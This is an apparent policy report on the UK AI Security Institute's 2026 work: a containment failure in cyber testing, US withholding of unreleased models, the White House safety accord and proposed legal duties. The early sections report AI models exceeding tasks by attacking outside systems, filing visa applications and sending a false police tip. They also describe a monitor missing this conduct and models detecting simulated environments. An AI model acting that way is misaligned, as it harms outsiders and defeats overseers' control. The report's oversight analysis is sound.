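- **Test design.** Designers must assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and limit in advance what it could do. Extra checks are meant to catch faulty instructions and make sure that each task has a permitted solution.

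The institute also looked for earlier incidents it might have missed. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, iTnews reported. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring.

Some testing continued during the pause. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute tested the model for the same kind of misconduct in a fully simulated environment before OpenAI released it. By early December, the institute had also run the newest OpenAI models on its hardest cyber range, in the test that Kovacs reported.

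The new precautions have drawbacks. Real attackers have internet access, so an agent tested without it may score lower than it would if a criminal used it. Full simulation removes the danger to outsiders, but models may notice that the environment is fake. GPT-6 Astra usually did, so the institute had to leave it out of its replay of the July attack. The institute is trying to make its simulations more realistic, but the more closely a simulation has to imitate the whole internet, the more chances a capable model has to find a flaw in it.

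Monitoring can also fail when a model wrongly concludes that a victim is simulated, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept that conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors, which checks activity afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in the company's own incident for this reason. Network controls are the more dependable of the institute's new protections because they do not rely on the model's reasoning. They also act before any damage occurs. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had warned that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

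The institute described its repairs as one phase of continuing work. It is more concerned about agents in places it does not control, such as AI companies' internal systems, where a capable model with privileged access might exceed its instructions without anyone intending misuse. It found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, but warned that such behaviour could become more common as models improve and more people can use them. It recommended that most organisations take ordinary security measures, including more careful checks of code offered by strangers.

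## The dispute over British access to unreleased American models

In September 2026 Anthropic released a powerful new model without first giving it to UK AISI. Later that month the press reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. In October the White House reportedly withdrew the request. The administration does not appear to have published the request or its withdrawal, so much of what is known comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

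### American influence over early access

The US government had been gaining influence over access to new models since June. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the executive order of 2 June offered developers a voluntary review in which the government would see a model before any other "trusted partner". Ten days later, export controls cut foreign users off from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. UK AISI had already tested both. Anthropic said that the institute, the US government and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch, Quartz (2026) reported.

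The administration also asked OpenAI to limit a release that month, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that many allies would welcome the easing of the controls on Anthropic, but that Washington was now regulating powerful AI in a way it had earlier indicated it would avoid.

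CNBC went further on 17 July, reporting that the administration now dictated which companies and organisations could use the newest models. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to ChinaTechNews' copy of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the users themselves through Project Glasswing and Daybreak, which give selected organisations early access for cyber defence.

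Constantin (2026) noted in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the White House called participation voluntary. An official also told CNBC that the White House did not approve releases. These statements do not quite answer the claim, because a government can leave the release to the company and still influence who gets access.

### The release of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. They have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. In its announcement, quoted in Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026), the company said the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with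 the US government to extend access to international partners.

The Financial Times then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American organisations had received it. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

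From 1 September the institute could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer and try to break its safeguards. But it would be too late for Anthropic to fix any weaknesses before launch, and the safeguards would have hidden much of the model's hacking ability. That ability had grown. In Anthropic's tests on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a fully working attack in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5.

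Other outsiders did test Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking its safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic says METR, 10a Labs and Gray Swan also tested the model. None of the four is a government body, so they are less likely than a state tester to have access to secret knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks.

### The request and its reversal

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to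 Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

All three people were anonymous, but they included officials of both governments, so the request very probably happened. Its exact wording and date are unknown. The lack of access to Anthropic's model is better established, because Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, acknowledged it himself.

The main evidence for the reversal is a Telegraph report of 11 October. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the newspaper reported that the administration had reinstated the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, The Straits Times reported. Google DeepMind's inclusion is puzzling because the September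 reports named only the other two companies. The White House may have asked Google as well, or the Telegraph may have listed the main developers whose models the institute tests.

The order of events before that is also unclear. Butcher and the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) both describe Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 as a response to the White House. But Anthropic released the model 23 days before Politico reported the request. The decision could have been a response only if the White House had made the request, or otherwise made its wishes known, by the end of August.

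The senior official implied this by telling Politico that holding models back had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Either the policy had exceptions, or American agencies had finished with Astra before the institute received it.

### Which models the institute missed

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and individual models were unavailable to the institute for longer. If the institute received Mythos 5.1 only after the reversal, it waited at least 40 days from the model's release, in addition to the testing time it had lost before the release. For Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, the equivalent wait was at least 19 days.

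| Model | Launched | UK AISI tested it before launch | First known UK AISI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | 23 October |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | 28 September |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | 23 October |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | None known |

Kelly identified the three models of 22 September as the subject of the White House request, though neither company confirmed this to him. If he is right, only one of the five models in the table reached the institute before launch. The results of 23 October, which come from the institute's study of the July testing incident, show that it had Mythos 5.1 within 52 days of the release, and possibly much sooner. That study covered one kind of misconduct, so it was narrower than the institute's usual tests before a launch.

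Access seems to have been close to normal since October. By early December the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, on its hardest hacking simulation. But the public record does not show whether that test came before the model's launch, or whether the institute received Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 early. It is also unclear whether the White House gave up its first look or stopped objecting once its own reviews were under way.

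### Washington's case for going first

The administration's stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software helps both attackers and defenders, so the first government to use it can repair its own networks before others know about the flaws. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely.

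The argument is weaker when applied to UK AISI, a small body of testers that had handled Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models for years. Jones reported that OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra's hacking capability as "critical", and the institute still tested it. By the time Politico reported the request, the companies had also launched Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Withholding these models from British testers could have protected only what the versions with fewer safeguards would have revealed.

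Withholding Mythos 5.1 from British testers could also have made American systems less safe, because British and American organisations run much of the same software, and a flaw that British testers found early would be worth fixing in both countries. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

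An American first look does not have to exclude Britain, but it easily can when the schedule is tight. Suppose a developer has a finished model *T* days before launch and American agencies have it to themselves for the first *R* days. The British institute then has

*T* − *R*

days left. If American agencies used all 30 days that the June order allows and the developer launched on day 35, UK AISI would have five days, and a launch on day 30 would leave it none. The developer could wait longer, but each extra week gives competitors time to launch first. If both institutes tested the model at the same time, as they did in 2024, nobody would lose testing time, though the Americans would give up their head start.

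Commentators suggested other motives. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy institute founded by the former prime minister, called the Mythos 5.1 decision "just the start of what is to come". According to TNW, he argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led group of institutes that rely on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Kommersant reported that President Trump has said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. These explanations are plausible, but no published account of the request gives any of them as its purpose.

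### The companies between two governments

Neither company has publicly explained its decisions. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. They did not object to the request, according to Kommersant, citing Politico.

The companies had strong reasons to comply. A few months earlier, the US government had cut off foreign customers from two of Anthropic's models within days of launch and pressed OpenAI to limit a release. A company that refused a request in September knew the next one might be an order. Britain had no comparable power over them. A company that wanted to please both governments would therefore side with Washington when the two disagreed, even if it valued the British tests.

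It is still unclear whether Anthropic was under pressure when it released Mythos 5.1. The company may have guessed what Washington wanted and acted on its own initiative, and British officials reportedly saw the decision as falling into line with the Trump administration. eWeek noted that Mythos 5 had also been restricted to selected American organisations after a government review, yet the institute was still able to test it. Nobody has publicly explained what changed between the two models.

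Anthropic still gives some European officials access to its models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks. Anthropic had released the model's successor nine days earlier. ENISA can still learn a good deal from the older model, but its findings will come too late to influence the launch of either one.

### The British response

The British government avoided publicly criticising Anthropic or the White House. The Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. According to the Financial Times, the decision privately worried people in the government and at the institute. Officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026)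 described a fear that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

This restraint made sense because the government had little leverage. It needed the companies' goodwill to get access to the next model, and a public quarrel might have made it harder for the White House to back down. Ministers worked privately. According to Butcher, the Telegraph credited the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, met President Trump in New York on 22 September, two days before the Politico report, but there is no public record that they discussed the institute.

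Other factors may have contributed to the change. Reuters saw it as a sign that the administration was softening towards international work on AI safety. Two days before the Telegraph report, the president's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. American agencies may also have finished reviewing the September models.

Britain does not appear to have agreed to stay quiet about regulation. On 12 October, the day after the reversal became public, Narayan was due to argue in a speech in London that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. He also planned to tighten the rules on how critical infrastructure operators report AI-related security breaches. As Butcher describes them, these proposals would not have required any developer to share a model with UK AISI.

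### Whether the testing incident played a part

The timing looks suspicious. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after UK AISI disclosed the July testing incident. Four weeks after the disclosure, it released Mythos 5.1 without the institute's tests. The reported reversal came ten days after the institute announced it had secured its test environment. A company or government worried about the institute's controls might have followed a similar timetable.

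No public evidence shows that it happened this way. The senior American official gave a different reason, and Anthropic gave none. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra while the riskiest cyber tests were still paused, although an OpenAI model had also misbehaved in July. The incident also does not explain why the White House would ask for new models to be held back generally, when the institute could have tested them for biological risks or weak safeguards without giving an agent internet access. Anthropic also does not seem to have regarded a containment failure as a reason to keep outsiders away. Its *System Card* disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had read files outside its test environment during another partner's tests, and rated the incident as low in severity.

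The incident may still have made the decision easier for someone who already wanted to limit British access. Ruling that out would take internal records from Anthropic or the White House.

### How unreliable voluntary access proved

After the release of Mythos 5.1, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". But Britain regained access within weeks without a law, a court case or a public threat. TNW wrote on 10 September that one missing model might be an isolated decision, and suggested that the next launch would show whether it was. The institute reportedly did not get early access to the next Anthropic model either.

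The recovery shows that the arrangement can be repaired, but it is poor evidence that the arrangement is reliable. An institute that tests models before release needs access to them before release. It can learn a great deal by studying Mythos 5.1 in October, but it is then too late to give Anthropic any warning it might have given in August. Access also returned the way it had disappeared, through a decision in Washington that Britain could influence but not control.

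A British law would not necessarily have done better. It could have penalised companies for launching in Britain without a test, giving Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to resist the White House. But the US government could have responded with export controls, as it did in June, and a company facing contradictory orders might have kept its model out of Britain. The weakness exposed in September came partly from the lack of a legal duty and partly from Britain's dependence on the US government's permission, which a British statute can't remove.

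The case for voluntary access is stronger when the only question is whether companies will cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI had given the institute access to unreleased models for about two years, and OpenAI was still doing so in early September. The arrangement failed when a more powerful government asked the companies to stop.

### Depending less on early access

McBride concluded that any British AI strategy that relied on the institute for more than two years was "unserious". Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November 2026, are more hopeful. They argue that UK AISI has much to offer beyond pre-deployment testing, and they propose shifting some of its effort to work that doesn't need an American company's consent.

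They propose, among other things, that the institute support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that test AI systems for others. The institute's testing software, Inspect, could become the industry's standard tool, which would make it cheaper to start a testing firm. The institute could also help define what a testing firm must be able to do before it checks AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that accredits testers and certifiers, could then certify the firms that qualify.

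The sector adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and the government has calculated that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. The two figures may measure somewhat different things, but the forecast still assumes very rapid growth, so it is an uncertain basis for redesigning a security institute.

Second, Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute lead research on neglected problems in AI security, such as AI verification or ways to identify AI agents and trace what they have done. The institute would work with the research agency ARIA and lend it technical staff. Much of this work could go ahead whoever controlled the newest models, because the actions of agents running on older models also need to be traceable.

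Both proposals have costs, some of which Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge:

- **A wider mandate.** Building up an industry goes beyond security research, so ministers would have to decide openly to change the institute's job.
- **Steady funding.** Firms will not build their business on Inspect unless they expect the government to maintain it for years.
- **Staff time.** Less pre-release testing would free some people, but the institute's technical team is small. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise against it becoming a research funder, although it already runs the £27 million Alignment Project.
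- **Independence.** An institute that is supposed to help British testing firms grow may find it harder to set demanding standards for them. Leaving certification to the accreditation service would reduce this problem.

The biggest cost is that neither proposal would tell ministers what an unreleased model can do. The institute could partly make up for this by testing products after launch and by studying open-weight models, which nobody in Washington can withhold once they are public. But the best open models were about four to seven months behind at hacking in July. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the institute estimated in February, a lag of *L* months means that the best closed models can complete tasks longer by a factor of

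2^(*L* / 4.7),

which is about 1.8 for a lag of four months and 2.8 for seven. A government that saw only open models would thus be preparing for attacks roughly half to a third as long as those the newest closed models could carry out. It could correct for the lag by extrapolating, but it would miss sudden jumps.

Giving up early access might also weaken the other work. Some specialists might leave for a company if the institute could no longer offer them priority access to top models. Firms would have less reason to adopt testing standards from an institute that no longer handled the most capable systems. Building up the new work while continuing to ask for early access would be safer, though it would put the most strain on staff. If the institute had expertise that CAISI and the companies lack, Washington would also have its own reason to keep sharing models with Britain.

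## The White House accord and proposals for legal duties

On 29 September 2026, while UK AISI was still waiting for access to new American models, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, like CAISI's testing agreements, but it covers checks that the companies arrange themselves. UK AISI published its own voluntary plan two weeks later. By then California and the European Union had made some duties compulsory, and British MPs were about to ask for the same.

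### What the companies signed

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not.

The text fills a single page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

1. Staff monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
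2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the staff running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is so short that it leaves most of the details to the companies, probably including how often auditors visit and what they may examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes the trade-offs. An in-house team exposes fewer secrets than an outside firm but invites more doubt about its independence. Frequent audits stay relevant, but they slow down development and safety staff. The accord sensibly addresses the doubt about independence by calling for both in-house and outside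 auditors.

Executives would find it harder to ignore a safety warning that had also gone to the board's committee of directors. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But directors answer to the company's owners, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government or the public what the auditors found.

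None of the layers gives CAISI a role either. A company could perhaps count CAISI's tests as an outside evaluation, but it could also hire a private firm instead. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, work that overlaps with that of CAISI's parent agency, NIST.

A company that breaks the accord faces no fine, because the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), however, enforces a general ban on deceiving consumers, and has used it against companies that broke public promises about privacy. It might do the same to a developer that advertised audits it never carried out, though it has announced no such plan.

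The signatories disagreed with the White House about how much the accord had settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", Basu reported, while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) wrote more favourably of self-regulation for the libertarian Cato Institute. He welcomed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading companies but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. This commitment seems to be either the accord or a companion to it.

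Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He announced a task force within a week.

### The task force and its reporting demand

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which is called the Super Intelligence Force. The chair of the FTC, a defence undersecretary and the head of the government's personnel office help him lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups the task force is meant to consult, which range from AI companies to religious organisations. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose specialists advised CAISI on its test of OpenAI's o1, has no visible role, as Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise,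 partnership challenges*.

The task force's first case came from Anthropic. On 8 October the company told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. The department had not processed any of them. Philadelphia police separately said they had received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model.

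The next day, the task force's leaders said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They added that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) calls the demand a mandate and prints the statement in full.

The statement has no legal force by itself. The task force's leaders cited no statute, did not define "incident" and set no penalty. They referred to the president's creation of the task force and to a "memorandum of understanding" with the frontier labs, presumably the accord. Neither can oblige a private company to report anything, because American officials need authority from Congress or the constitution to impose such a duty.

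The administration could look for a legal basis. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to make developers report on large training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Companies may comply anyway. The government showed in June that it could use export controls against a developer, and it is also a large customer. But this pressure depends on who applies it and to whom. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a security risk. Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the accord for the company, gave $25 million with his wife to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025. There is no evidence that the task force treats the two companies differently, but a law with a fixed penalty would give it less room to do so.

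On 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, according to Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the defence undersecretary, Emil Michael, would build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders had therefore declared reporting compulsory before there was a system to receive the reports. A White House account of the October meeting did not mention any discussion of new laws or rules.

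Clayton runs the working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office had asked developers to hold new models back from UK AISI. On 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), the task force discussed standards for AI developers and how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

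### Britain's best-practice plan

The UK AI Security Institute's plan of 12 October follows from a speech the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave at the United Nations on 22 September. He committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The institute wants to develop the technical practices with companies and other governments, but does not seek to make them compulsory. The results could later inform formal technical standards.

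The institute argues that AI's capabilities have outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. A tester who received such a model two weeks before its announcement would have missed at least four weeks when staff already had access to it.

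The British plan could supply independent input on what good controls look like, which the accord lacks. An auditor needs a description of good controls to judge whether a company's controls "work". Under the accord, the companies will write that description together, and they have an interest in standards they can easily meet. UK AISI has spent three years testing models and breaking safeguards, so it can point to weaknesses that the companies might prefer to leave out. It also learned from its own failure in July that a test environment needs live monitoring.

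Best practice can gain force without a new law. A government department could require it in a contract, an insurer could make it a condition of cover, and a judge in a negligence case could treat it as evidence of reasonable care. But this usually takes years, and none of these steps would give UK AISI a right to see an unreleased model.

### What the laws require

The table compares these voluntary arrangements with three laws.

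| Arrangement | Must developers give a public body access to models? | Must they report incidents to one? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | No | Nobody |
| Task force statement | No | Officials demand it, but without a stated legal basis | No enforcer or penalty specified |
| UK AISI's plan | No | No | Nobody |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | Yes, normally within 15 days | The state attorney general |
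| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Yes, within 72 hours | The state attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the AI Office requests it | Yes | The European Commission, through its AI Office |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law would have helped CAISI or UK AISI get access to a model. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that will also require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois audits resemble the accord's outside audit but are mandatory. They still give access to an auditor rather than to a public testing body.

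California also requires developers to report a much narrower set of incidents than the task force wants to hear about. SB 53 covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's visa applications misled a government department but hurt nobody, so they would probably fall outside the definition. How California implements the law will matter elsewhere too, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment.

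No federal AI law currently requires developers to give CAISI a model or report an incident, and there are only proposals at the federal level. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that safety advocates called weaker than the main bill already there, according to TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to test more rigorously for models that escape their test environments, Johnson reported.

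The EU has gone furthest, since its AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a general-purpose model, through an interface or even its source code, to check the developer's compliance or investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A first violation of New York's RAISE Act carries a fine of at most $1 million, which such a company might treat as a minor expense.

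The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice sets the timetable. Signatories report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must also look for incidents, for instance by monitoring the media and giving users a way to report problems. This duty could matter more than the deadline, because Anthropic discovered the visa applications only in late September, weeks after the last of them, and a deadline that started at discovery would not have brought them to light sooner.

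The EU's power over access to models is mainly investigative and does not include a right to test every model before launch. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Claude Mythos 5 too late to influence its launch. ENISA cannot use the AI Office's powers, but its experience suggests that a strong law does not guarantee European testers timely access to new models.

### Legislation in Britain

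Britain has no comparable law. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026*, one speaker called for the government's AI principles to have a statutory basis and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". A government witness told a parliamentary committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit AI, according to a transcript from UK Parliament. He said the government's approach was to build expertise in the public sector, largely through UK AISI, and then regulate quickly where things go wrong.

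The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of MPs from three parties, wants more than this. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety, including the lack of any statutory power to access models, any compulsory incident reporting or any power to stop a model's deployment. The committee also wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and better protection for whistleblowers.

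British governments normally reply to such reports within two months, so no response was due yet in early December. UK AISI's October plan gives some idea of the likely answer. The institute published it to contribute to the prime minister's commitment and ruled out mandatory requirements from the start.

### What a law could add

As the committee points out, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public body and a company disagree about a model's safety. Both sides usually benefit from finding a flaw that engineers can fix in a week, but their interests overlap much less if the tester thinks the launch should wait three months. UK AISI could then warn ministers, but ministers would have no AI law to use against the company.

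Competition makes this worse, because a company that waits for testers lets its rivals launch first. If every developer had to wait the same length of time, none would fall behind by waiting. A company might therefore support a legal duty on all developers, even if it would be reluctant to make the same commitment alone.

A law would also help the public interpret silence. When reporting is voluntary, a developer that has disclosed no incidents may have had none or may have withheld them. The developers that report most can easily look the most dangerous. Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications led the task force to reprimand it publicly, and other companies may have noticed.

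### What a law could cost

Voluntary cooperation has given testers deeper access than any of these laws is likely to. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's engineers worked with UK AISI's testers for months. Legislators could make a company hand over a model, but they would struggle to make its engineers help the testers. If a tester's findings could lead to a fine, company lawyers would want to check every document before sharing it, and the company might supply only what the law required.

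Laws also become outdated quickly in such a fast-changing field. UK AISI rebuilt its test environment within about nine weeks of the July incident. California's legislators wrote their definition of a serious incident in 2025, before the recent series of cases in which models hacked into outside systems, and they would have to pass another bill to widen it.

The EU has partly solved this by putting the duty in the Act and the details in a code that officials and companies can revise more easily. Aviation offers a way to deal with the fear of punishment. Airlines must report accidents to the authorities, but pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which is not the aviation regulator. A government could similarly make another body responsible for fines and keep UK AISI or CAISI as a technical tester. Companies would still worry about what the tester passed on, so the law would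 have to limit what it could share.

Incident reporting seems the better place to start. A company can write a report without revealing how its model works, and the information is useful even if the company provides it grudgingly. Compulsory access is harder to design, because the quality of a test depends heavily on the developer's help. It would probably work best as a minimum, giving testers the right to receive each new model some weeks before launch while they continued to arrange deeper work with companies.

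### Access for an ally

Even a good national law could guarantee access to models only for the government that passed it. If Congress made developers give their models to CAISI, UK AISI would still need the companies' permission and would still lose access if the US government told them to wait. A British law would also have limited reach, since most of the leading developers, as the committee acknowledges, have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

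It proposes an international convention on AI safety as a solution, and suggests that Britain could help to secure one while it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. A convention could require its members to let developers share models with other members' testing bodies. But it would do little to improve access unless the United States joined, and American negotiators would then be giving up a freedom they used as recently as September.

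In the meantime, Britain could ask for something smaller, such as a written American promise that developers could share a model with UK AISI once the 30 days in the June executive order were over. The institute would still lose some testing time, but it would know when it could get access.
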